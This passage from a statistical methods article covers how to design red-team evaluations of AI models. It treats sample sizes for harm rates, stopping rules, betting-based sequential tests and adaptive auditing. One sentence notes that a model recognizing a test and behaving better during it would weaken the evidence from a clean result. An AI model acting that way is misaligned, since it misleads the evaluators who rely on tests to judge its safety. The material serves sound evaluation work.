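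Showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models near that limit. It takes 299 prompts to show that a rate is below 1%, but 4,670 prompts per model to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

### How much a clean result proves

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change the odds that the harm rate is elevated rather than acceptable, where the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate, gives the new odds.

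With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, a clean result divides the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%, and for 0.01% and 0.005%, by less than 3%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even the less safe model would probably have produced one. Kaur calculates that with a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

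When the elevated rate is 1%, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the acceptable rate, because an evaluator should expect about five harmful responses at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable one. For rarer harms, a single failure is evidence for the elevated rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the acceptable rate.

So far this treats the attack as a fixed list of prompts. Kaur's more general version replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a testing procedure draws out harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀, the same chance if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for n clean repetitions is then

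[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed list of prompts that each succeed 0.1% of the time against unsafe models and 0.05% against acceptable ones would need about 4,400 failures to cut the odds as much. Five failures of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones cut the odds less than one failure of the first campaign, although both have the same success rate against unsafe models. An evaluator choosing attacks for a certification should therefore prefer those that best separate safe models from unsafe ones, which may not be the attacks with the highest ASR.

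Kaur's numbers are illustrative, and real values are hard to get. To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs to try the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If a model recognized the test and behaved better during it, a clean result would also be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, but many test sets contain families of prompts built from one template. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 3.4, so 299 prompts give about as much information as 88 independent ones. For attacks that learn from earlier attempts, n is the number of whole campaigns.

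The larger assumption is that the test resembles real use. Finding no harm on the test prompts is evidence about other prompts only if there is reason to expect similar results on both. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks, because ordinary users are not attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether they do.

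### Repeated attempts and new kinds of failure

An evaluator with a clean result for single attempts may want to make a claim about an attacker who keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that an AI agent can complete only by passing several milestones in order. Evaluators often test agents on such tasks by starting them at each milestone in turn. The paper re-examines a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

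At 97.5% confidence, forty failures in forty runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row, which has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. The agent could then make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task reached 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the corresponding minimum is 10 attempts.

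The difference between 169 and 10 comes entirely from what the agent loses when it fails. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test provides no way to check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failures would violate it.

A developer can fix the failures that testing reveals, but may also want to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on that probability, and the limit remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop testing.

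A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI model had sorted the failures into 538 types. The chance of encountering a new type began at about 15% and took thousands of sessions to fall below 10%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. Using a cheaper automatic judge with occasional human checks cut human labels to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

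Li and colleagues' limit applies to how often new failures occur, not to how bad they are. They note that no amount of sampling can limit the expected damage if an event too rare to appear in the test could cause unlimited harm. The result also depends on what counts as a new type of failure, since testing will keep finding new types for longer if the categories are finer.

### Where a better design can save

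Stopping early saves the most queries when the gap between models is wide, as it is under attack 2. It is also likely to save queries when the evaluator plans for a small gap but the true gap is large. An evaluator who plans for rates of 30% and 20% will need 291 goals per model, but if the true rates are 45% and 15%, about 33 would have been enough. A rule for stopping early is useful because the evaluator can't know the true rates beforehand.

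An adaptive design has less room to save queries when the gap between models is five to ten points. Detecting a gap that size takes a few hundred goals per model, or fewer if the discordant share is small. The adaptive design helps mainly by moving attempts to these comparisons from ones that are already settled.

When both models' success rates are around 1%, there are too few successes to compare, and no rule for stopping or moving attempts can fix that. Detecting that one rate is half the other takes 9,340 attempts across the two models, almost twice as many as the whole example grid contains. Testing many pairs of models at once raises that number further.

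Hickey and colleagues suggest several options when the required sample is too large to collect, such as calculating the power of the largest feasible sample, pooling data with other groups, or choosing a more common outcome. In red teaming, the last option could mean using a stronger attack. If it raised the two rates from 1% and 0.5% to 10% and 5%, the required sample would fall from 4,670 goals per model to 432, but the claim would then be about resistance to the stronger attack.

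## Stopping at planned checks

In the comparison of 30% with 20%, the results may look clear long before the last of the 291 goals. Stopping at the first ordinary p-value below 0.05 raises the error rate, although looking at the results early does no harm in itself.

### Why repeated looks cause false positives

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this practice leads researchers to conclude that two equally good treatments differ.

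| Equally spaced looks, each tested at 5% | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited checks, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference between two equally resistant models reaches 100%. The observed gap between them fluctuates as results come in and sometimes crosses the threshold. A single test at the end measures the gap only once, when an early lucky streak has usually faded. An evaluator who stops at the first crossing never collects the data that would have cancelled the streak.

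A second look less than doubles the error rate because the two tests share data. The correlation between the test statistics after n₁ and n₂ goals is √(n₁/n₂), or 0.71 if the first look comes halfway. *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lectures on clinical trials, gives an extreme example with looks after 10 and 10,000 observations, where the two tests are nearly independent and the error rate is almost 9.75%.

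A more exact test doesn't prevent repeated checks from raising the type I error rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares the success rates of robot-control programs, found that repeating Barnard's test, a standard small-sample test for comparing two success rates, also pushed the error rate above its limit.

In a survey of cancer trials included in Pocock's paper, 33 of 40 investigators had analyzed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

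### Group sequential designs

A group sequential design allows a few looks, planned in advance, and demands stronger evidence at each so that the total type I error rate stays at 5%. The evaluator makes four decisions before the first attempt:

1. The maximum sample, which is the number of goals per model if the comparison never stops early.
2. The number of looks, including the final analysis. They are usually equally spaced.
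3. The test statistic, computed at each look from all the data so far. For two success rates this is z, the observed difference divided by its standard error.
4. The boundary, which is the critical value that z must reach at each look, in either direction, for the evaluator to stop and declare a difference.

Many boundaries give a total error rate of 5%. Pocock's uses the same critical value at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the look number. *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Normally Distributed Outcome Variables* (Grayling, Wason and Mander, 2017) describes both as members of one family, in which a single parameter sets how steeply the boundary falls. The critical values for five looks and α = 0.05 are as follows.

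| Look | Pocock: critical value | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming: critical value | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

An evaluator who may stop early needs a larger maximum sample to keep the same power, because the final test is stricter than an ordinary one. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* reports that a five-look design with 80% power needs a maximum sample 23% larger than a fixed design under Pocock's boundary, but only 3% larger under O'Brien and Fleming's. If the planned difference is real, the average sample is smaller than the fixed one. At 90% power, it is 68% of the fixed sample under Pocock's boundary and 75% under O'Brien and Fleming's. Jennison (2024),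 in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, gives 60 to 70% of the fixed sample as the typical average for such designs.

Adding a second look provides most of the reduction in average sample size. In Pocock's calculations for 90% power, two looks cut the average sample by 22% compared with a fixed sample analyzed once at the end, five looks cut it by 31%, and 20 looks by 33%. The maximum sample size grew with the number of looks, from 10% above the fixed sample with two looks to 33% above it with 20.

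The choice of boundary can decide the result. Pocock illustrated his method with a lymphoma trial in which 23 of 67 patients responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to another. At the fifth and last look, the p-value was about 0.04. His boundary requires a p-value below 0.016, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive". Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the same data would have counted as a difference. An evaluator who chose the boundary after seeing the results could therefore get whichever answer they preferred.

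### 30% against 20%, worked through

Suppose the evaluator chooses five looks and O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. The maximum is then 1.03 × 291, or 300 goals per model, with a look after every 60. Each model faces its own goals, one attempt per goal, and the results might come in like this:

| Goals per model | Successes against A | Successes against B | z | Critical value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
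| 60 | 19 | 11 | 1.69 | 4.56 | Continue |
| 120 | 37 | 22 | 2.25 | 3.23 | Continue |
| 180 | 55 | 33 | 2.70 | 2.63 | Stop, declare a difference |

An ordinary test would have found a difference at the second look. Under this design, the comparison stops at the third look, after 180 goals per model, and costs $1,440 instead of the fixed design's $2,328. The observed gap of 12.2 points probably overstates the true one, because a comparison is more likely to stop when chance has widened the gap.

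Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, if the overall success rate is about 25%, the evaluator stops when the attack has succeeded on about 22 more goals against one model than against the other. The required lead is the same after 60 goals as after 300. Only a very large difference between the models would produce that lead in the first 60 goals, so the evaluator rarely stops at the first check.

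The next table compares designs that all have 80% power to distinguish 30% from 20%. It lists the average number of goals per model for each design, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Design | Maximum | Average if rates are 30% and 20% | Average if rates are equal | Average if rates are 45% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 291 | 291 | 291 | 291 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 300 | 238 | 298 | 110 |
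| Pocock, five looks | 360 | 233 | 351 | 75 |

If the gap between the models is as wide as planned, both designs save around a fifth of the fixed design's cost. If the gap is three times as wide, Pocock's design saves about three quarters and O'Brien and Fleming's saves more than 60%. If the models are equally resistant, neither design saves anything, and Pocock's costs a fifth more than the fixed design.

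Clinical trials mostly use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary or something close to it. Zhang gives several reasons, including that most trials find no difference and that early data are less reliable. *Interim Monitoring* adds that Pocock himself advises against his own boundary. Early data can be unreliable in red teaming too, because the first batches often expose faults in the test software or the judge. Still, an evaluator who expects many lopsided comparisons, such as attack 2's rates of 70% and 10%, has a good reason to prefer Pocock's boundary.

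If the evaluator tests both models on the same goals, they use McNemar's statistic at each look with the same critical values. The paired comparison that needed 167 goals in a fixed design would need at most about 172.

Some attempts will still be running, or waiting for a judge, when the results cross the boundary, so the plan should state whether those attempts count. Pocock warned that investigators who see interim results may change how they treat patients. In red teaming, human attackers who learn that model B is ahead may try harder against it or give up, so the plan should also require whoever analyzes the interim data to keep the results from the attackers.

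### Looks at unplanned times

Evaluators can't easily keep looks equally spaced when a provider's service fails or a judge falls behind. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 by specifying a spending function instead of a list of critical values. The function sets how much of the 5% error rate the evaluator may use by the time a share t of the maximum sample has been collected. It starts at zero and reaches 5% at t = 1. At each look, software computes the critical value that brings the total used so far up to the allowed amount.

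Lewis (2023), in *An Introduction to Group Sequential Methods*, uses a simple family of these functions:

error spent by t = α × t^ρ

With ρ = 1, the evaluator has spent 2.5 of the 5 percentage points by the halfway mark, and the boundary resembles Pocock's. With ρ = 3, they have spent only 0.6 points by then, and the boundary is closer to O'Brien and Fleming's.

Suppose the evaluator checks the 300-goal design after 87 goals (29% of the maximum), after 165 (55%) and at the end. With the spending function that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, *Interim Monitoring* gives critical values of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97 for the three checks. The cumulative probability of a false positive is then 0.006% by the first check, 0.5% by the second and 5% by the last.

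The number of looks can also change, but only for reasons unrelated to the results. An evaluator who sees z = 2.7 at the second look and responds by scheduling another look ten goals later is again checking for a moment when chance pushes the result past the threshold.

The evaluator can also time the looks by the standard error instead of the number of goals, which protects the power when the assumed rates are wrong. Detecting a 10-point gap with five O'Brien–Fleming looks requires a final standard error of about 3.5 points. That means 300 goals per model at rates of 30% and 20%, but about 400 at 50% and 40%. Zhang recommends this approach when the assumed rates are guesses.

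### Stopping for futility

The designs so far stop early only to declare a difference, so they save almost nothing on models that are equally resistant. Futility stopping ends a comparison that is unlikely to show a difference that matters. The usual guide is conditional power, the probability that the comparison would declare a difference if it ran to its maximum, given the results so far:

conditional power = Φ{ [z√t + θ(1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t) }

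Here z is the current test statistic, t is the share of the maximum sample already collected, and c is the final critical value. θ is the expected final value of z under an assumed true difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a probability. The term z√t is the evidence so far, and θ(1 − t) is the evidence expected from the remaining goals.

Suppose that after 180 of the 300 goals, the attack has succeeded 45 times against A and 42 times against B, so z = 0.37 and t = 0.6. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, as planned, θ is 2.85 and, with c = 2.04, the conditional power is about 17%. If the true gap is instead the one observed so far, the conditional power is below 1%. *Interim Monitoring* gives 10 to 20% as the common threshold for considering a stop, and says that evaluators mainly use the conditional power based on the planned difference.

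A futility rule rarely stops a comparison at an early check. Even if no gap has appeared after 60 of the 300 goals, conditional power under the planned difference is still about 60%.

Every futility rule gives up some power, because a few of the comparisons it stops would have reached significance. If the evaluator stops only when conditional power under the planned difference is at most 20%, at least 80% of the stopped comparisons would have failed anyway, so a design that would otherwise miss 20% of real differences would miss at most 25%. Keeping 80% power requires a slightly larger maximum sample size. In simulations of website experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that futility stopping without this increase left power well below its 80% target. With one interim look and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, restoring the power raised the maximum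 from 500 users per group to between 502 and 519, depending on the stopping rule.

Futility rules are either binding or non-binding. Under a binding rule, the evaluator must stop when the results fall below the futility boundary. This ends some comparisons that would have gone on to produce a false positive, so the final critical value can be a little lower. If the evaluator ignores the rule and continues, the type I error rate rises above 5%. Under a non-binding rule, the critical value is not lowered, so the error rate stays within 5% whether or not the evaluator follows the rule. Lewis describes non-binding rules as the more usual choice. They also suit red teaming, where a developer may well ask to have the remaining goals tested after a comparison has looked futile.

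Grayling and colleagues give an example of a two-look design that can stop early with or without declaring a difference. At the halfway look, the evaluator declares a difference if |z| is at least 2.2 and stops without declaring one if |z| is below 0.73. Otherwise the comparison continues to the end, where the critical value is 2.07. Scaled to 30% against 20%, the design would need at most about 325 goals per model. On average it would need about 236 if the gap is real and 233 if the models are equal, compared with 298 or more for the five-look designs above. The type I error rate in their example is 5.3%, because the method meets its targets only approximately.

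Stopping for futility is a poor choice when people need a convincing negative result. *Interim Monitoring* cites trials of testosterone in older men. The investigators planned no futility rule because doctors were already prescribing the treatment and would not change their practice on weak evidence. A developer who wants to replace one safeguard with a cheaper one has a similar need, because the decision depends on how large a difference the data can exclude.

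### No difference found is not equality

In the futility example, the attack had succeeded on 25% of goals against A and 23.3% against B. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points in A's favor to 10.5 points in B's. Using the third look's critical value of 2.63 instead of 1.96 widens it to about 10 points in A's favor and 13.5 in B's. The 10-point gap the evaluator set out to detect is still possible. If a comparison stops for futility or runs out of budget, the evaluator should therefore report it as unresolved and include the interval.

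To claim that two models are about equally resistant, the evaluator has to set in advance an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The comparison can stop and conclude equivalence once the interval for the difference, adjusted for repeated checks, lies entirely within the margin.

Showing that two models' success rates differ by less than a set margin usually takes more data than finding a difference. If both true rates are 20% and the margin is 5 points either way, the ordinary interval needs at least 492 goals per model to fit inside the margin, and at that size it fits only if the observed rates are identical. A 2-point margin needs at least 3,073 goals per model. Adjusting for several looks raises both figures.

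### Results on 206 models

The 80% reduction in examples that Arviv and colleagues found for image-and-text models was at a tolerance of plus or minus 2.5 points on each score. A tolerance of 3 points required about 15% of the examples, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half.

The comparison experiments used 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. Each comparison started with 600 examples, added 100 at a time, and used Pocock's boundary to decide when to stop. When the models were more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually reduced the number of examples by at least 60%. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set of 14,400. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, many of the closest pairs also stopped early. In a simulated decision about whether a new model beat the current one by at least 2 points, the method used 63% of the examples on average.

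The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The gap comes more from the amount of data than from the stopping rule, because the sequential method could use up to 14,400 examples when a pair was close. Arviv and colleagues note that a fixed test is more powerful at the same sample size. With the sequential rule, however, the evaluator does not have to guess beforehand which pairs need more than 1,200 examples.

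Arviv and colleagues did not correct for testing 1,000 pairs at once. Doing so would have required more examples or separated fewer pairs. Margins chosen for capability scores also don't carry over to red teaming. Models with attack success rates of 0.3% and 1.5% are within 2 percentage points of each other, but the attack succeeds five times as often against the second.

### Low success rates

All the critical values above assume that z follows a normal distribution. Lewis warns that this approximation can be much less reliable at early checks, when there is little data, and low success rates make the problem worse. Suppose that after 60 goals per model, an attack has succeeded six times against A and never against B. The formula gives z = 2.51, which crosses Pocock's boundary and corresponds to a p-value of 0.012. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the six successes,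 gives a p-value of 0.027, which is too high to stop the comparison.

The simplest remedy is to compute an exact p-value at each look and compare it with a threshold. A method by Haybittle and Peto suits this well. The evaluator stops early only if p is at most 0.001, and subtracts 0.001 from the final threshold of 0.05 for each interim look, so four interim looks leave 0.046 for the end. *Interim Monitoring* points out that the method is valid for any test and any timing of the looks, because the error rates at the separate looks add up to at most 5%. The interim threshold is so strict that the evaluator seldom stops early.

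With shared goals, the evaluator can build an exact design by treating each discordant pair as a fair coin toss when there is no true difference. One such design first checks the results after ten discordant pairs, and stops and declares a difference if all ten point the same way. Otherwise it continues to 20 and declares a difference if the split is 15 to 5 or more uneven. The chance of a false difference is 0.2% at the first check and 4.0% at the second, or 4.2% in total, however rare successes are.

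However, if the true success rates were 1% and 0.5% and successes were independent across the two models, ten discordant pairs would take about 670 goals. The full design would take twice as many goals and detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

A computer can also search for the boundary with the smallest average sample. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, did this by simulating thousands of possible trials. Their boundaries needed 5 to 10% fewer observations on average than Pocock's or Lan and DeMets's, and 25 to 35% fewer than O'Brien and Fleming's. They typically spent much of the error rate at the early looks. The search minimizes the average sample for one assumed difference between the models, so it ignores how large a sample is needed when the models turn out to be equal. For success-or-failure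 outcomes, Ham and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Silva and colleagues. It finds the best boundary exactly, without simulation or a normal approximation, because the number of possible results is finite.

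## Stopping after any query

With planned checks, the evaluator must still wait for the next one before stopping. When attempts finish one at a time and cost several dollars each, the evaluator may want to check after every one, which Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows.

### Wald's test

The test chooses between two success rates that the evaluator fixes in advance. Suppose a policy treats an attack success rate of 10% as acceptable and 20% as unacceptable, and the evaluator runs one attack against one model. After each attempt, they add to a running total the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 20% than at 10%:

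- a success adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693
- a failure adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

Let α be the accepted chance of choosing 20% when the rate is 10%, and β the chance of the opposite mistake. The evaluator stops and chooses 20% if the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], and stops and chooses 10% if it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. An opening run of four successes or 14 failures would end the test. Nine successes and 29 failures give a total of 2.82, just enough to choose 20%.

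The expected number of attempts is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per attempt. If the true rate is 20%, the total ends at 2.77 about 80% of the time and at −1.56 otherwise, for an average of 1.91. Each attempt adds 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 on average, so the test takes about 43 attempts. If the true rate is 10%, it takes about 37. A one-sided test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates needs about 69.

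No other test with error rates as low has a smaller average sample at either of the two success rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that this result holds for exact boundaries, while Wald's formulas give approximate ones. The formulas are based on the total landing exactly on a boundary, but a success when the total is 2.5 takes it past the boundary to 3.2. Because of this overshoot, the formulas guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. In the example, the type I error rate could be as high as 6.25%. Even so, two published software packages use the approximate boundaries.

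Moving the boundaries to ln(1/α) = 3.00 and ln β = −1.61 keeps both error rates within their limits but makes the test slightly longer. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the added length by giving each result a little more weight, to make up for the evidence that would be wasted by overshooting a boundary. Their version never stops later than the unadjusted test with these boundaries.

Wrong assumed rates are a bigger problem. Suppose the evaluator took the 10% from an old test of model A and wants to know whether model B is worse. If both models now have a true rate of 12%, the test will choose 20% about 14% of the time, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that B is worse. If the true rate is 15%, neither 10% nor 20% is correct. The test chooses 20% about 41% of the time and takes about 53 attempts on average. It also has no maximum length, so a single run can go well beyond 69 attempts.

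Choosing the rates from the data doesn't solve this. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, tried it on a different problem, deciding when a language model has answered a question enough times to trust its most common answer. They set the two rates from the first few answers and reset them whenever a different answer became the most common. The method worked well in practice but lost Wald's guarantee, which requires hypotheses fixed beforehand. A red-team evaluator who runs 30 attempts, uses the results to choose two rates, and then tests those rates on the same attempts loses the guarantee for the same reason.

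### Betting against the null hypothesis

Wald's test can be read as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the success rate is 10%. Each success doubles the money, and each failure leaves eight ninths of it. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The evaluator can't expect to make money from fair bets, so a large gain is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a general method that statisticians have built on this idea. An e-value is the payoff of a bet that costs $1 and pays back at most $1 on average if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is the evaluator's wealth over a series of such bets, and under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most $1 whenever they stop.

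Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns wealth into a test. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the threshold is $20. Suppose the evaluator plans to quit on reaching $20. If they reached it more than 5% of the time, their average wealth on quitting would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game.

The inequality holds over the whole run at once, so the evaluator can check after every attempt, stop for any reason, or continue after a pause. If wealth reaches $20 and later falls to $8, the rejection still stands. An evaluator who prefers p-values can report 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which remains valid however often they check.

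The evaluator must fix the size of each bet before seeing the result it applies to, but may use all earlier results to choose it. They should also never stake all their wealth, because once it reaches zero it stays there whatever the later evidence.

### A paired test of two models

For two models tested on the same goals, the evaluator can bet on the discordant pairs, the goals on which the attack succeeds against only one model. If the models are equally resistant, each discordant pair is a fair coin toss. With a stake of 40% of current wealth, a success against only model A multiplies wealth by 1.4, and a success against only model B multiplies it by 0.6. These multipliers average to 1, so the bet is fair.

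After 30 discordant pairs, 22 against A and 8 against B, wealth is

1.4²² × 0.6⁸ = 27.5

This is above 20, so the evaluator can declare A weaker. If the split is 20 to 10, wealth is only about 5, and the test continues. With an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 30 discordant pairs, the evaluator would have declared a difference at that split (p = 0.049).

These figures assume that the evaluator bet in advance on A being the weaker model. To allow for either model being weaker, the evaluator can add a mirrored bet that gains when B fails. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of how AI models read stock-price charts, notes that such a pair of bets has twice the error rate of one. Each bet's wealth must therefore reach 40 to keep the total error rate at 5%. In the earlier example of attack 1, a split of 14 to 2 gives a wealth of 40.003, and a split of 27 to 15 gives about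 4.

Wald's test of 50% against 70% uses the same multipliers, 1.4 and 0.6, so they work best if 70% of discordant pairs fall on one side. The next table gives the approximate average number of discordant pairs needed to reach a wealth of 20 for two bet sizes. The last column gives the number for a fixed one-sided test.

| True share against A | Stake of 40% | Stake of 20% | Fixed test with 80% power |
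|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 30 | 15 |
| 70% | 36 | 49 | 37 |
| 60% | Wealth tends to shrink | 149 | 153 |

If the true share is 60%, an evaluator who stakes 40% will probably lose money even though A is weaker. The type I error rate is still at most 5%, but the test has little power. Ramdas and colleagues describe two remedies. The evaluator can divide the starting dollar among several bet sizes and add up the results, or adjust the stake as the results come in.

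The evaluator can also add a lower boundary, as in Wald's test, and stop without declaring a difference if wealth falls to 0.2. If the true share is 70%, this boundary causes the test to miss at most 20% of real differences. If the models are equally resistant, it ends the comparison after fewer than 20 discordant pairs on average, whereas the group sequential designs without futility stopping nearly always ran to their maximum.

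*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the paired betting test to AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and must decide whether each new version is an improvement. The usual rule is to keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. In experiments where no large improvement was available, agents using that rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of these brought no gain on fresh problems. Agents using the betting test kept almost none. When the experiment included one large improvement, agents using the betting test found it with about 18% fewer evaluations than agents using the usual rule.

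ZayxShawn stresses that the error guarantee applies to each proposed change separately, so false acceptances can still add up over a long run. The test also doesn't guarantee a particular level of power. In a version with a smaller improvement, worth about 18 percentage points, the agents using the test gained 14 points.

The guarantee requires each discordant pair to be equally likely to favor either side, given the earlier pairs. This condition fails if the evaluator treats five goals built from one template as five separate bets. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* groups dependent pairs into independent blocks and places one bet per block. In red teaming, a block could be a family of goals or, for an attack that learns from earlier attempts, a whole campaign.

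If the claim covers only the 200 listed goals, the evaluator can make use of the list being finite. An attack that leads by 12 goals with 10 left can't lose its lead. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) applies betting to a fixed list of benchmark questions and shows that the guarantee is exact if the questions come up in random order. An evaluator who runs the goals in the order someone wrote them, with all the fraud goals first, doesn't have that guarantee.

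### Confidence sequences

A bet against a 50% share tests only whether the models differ. The evaluator can get a range of plausible values by also betting against every other possible share. The range contains each share against which wealth is still below 20. As results come in, these ranges form a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability they all contain the true share.

To calculate it, the evaluator can spread the starting dollar evenly over all possible shares. After a pairs against A and b against B, their wealth from betting against a share m is

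[a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!] / [m^a × (1 − m)^b]

For a split of 22 to 8, wealth is about 187 against a share of 40%, so the evaluator can rule out that share. Wealth is only 5.9 against 50%, so equal resistance remains possible. The shares that remain possible run from 46% to 92%. An ordinary 95% interval for a sample fixed at 30 pairs would run from about 54% to 88%.

The evenly spread bet gives 5.9, compared with 27.5 for the 40% stake, because the evaluator put only a small part of the money on shares near 70%. Spreading the bet evenly protects against a bad guess about the true share, but the money grows more slowly than it would have with a good guess.

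To make a claim about the gap between two attack success rates, the evaluator must bet on every goal, including those with the same result for both models. The evaluator scores each goal as +1 if the attack succeeds only against A, −1 if it succeeds only against B, and 0 otherwise. To test a candidate gap g, the evaluator multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(x − g) after each goal, where x is the goal's score and λ is the size of the bet. The confidence interval contains the candidate gaps for which wealth stays low.

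A confidence sequence can also end a comparison without a winner. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, suggest stopping for futility once the interval's upper end falls below the smallest difference that matters. Evaluators can use the same interval to declare two models equivalent, without further adjustment for repeated checks.

### Auditing with freely chosen cases

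So far the evaluator has chosen only when to stop. Many red-teamers also choose the next case based on what has worked, which makes the observed success rate useless as an estimate of the average success rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, by Siyu Zhou and colleagues, examines what evaluators can still prove from such a search.

The paper defines a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of all cases, 5% in the experiments, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. It then sets up two opposed null hypotheses:

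- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's way of searching will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and keep sampling from failing groups after that.

At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it and bets on the result. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the chosen group scores 65%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 = 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the model's null hypothesis.

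Declaring a pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can have more power than its type I error rate. For example, after 30 clean cases in a budget of 40, the auditor might still find a failure mode at case 35. Until then, the results can be the same as those of an auditor who will never find one, so a test that often declared a pass for the second auditor would also do so for the first.

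Evidence for a pass therefore starts to accumulate only at case m. If the auditor then bets on a score of 95% against the 85% threshold, each right answer multiplies wealth by 1.12, so wealth reaches 20 only after 27 right answers in a row. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass is at case 66.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the right and wrong answers so they knew where the weakness was. In the version with the largest weakness, accuracy was 25 to 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. The auditor could label up to 250 answers, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times.

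Auditors who learned from earlier answers found the weakness far more often than those who followed a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who was told the weakness's location needed only 15 to 25 answers. No method reported a weakness when there was none. The strongest betting method estimated the failure rate as it went and split its stake among bets that started at different times, because an auditor usually needs a while to find the weakness.

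Under the sampling plans set in advance, models that had a weakness often passed. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were correct, because those particular audits would not have found the weakness.

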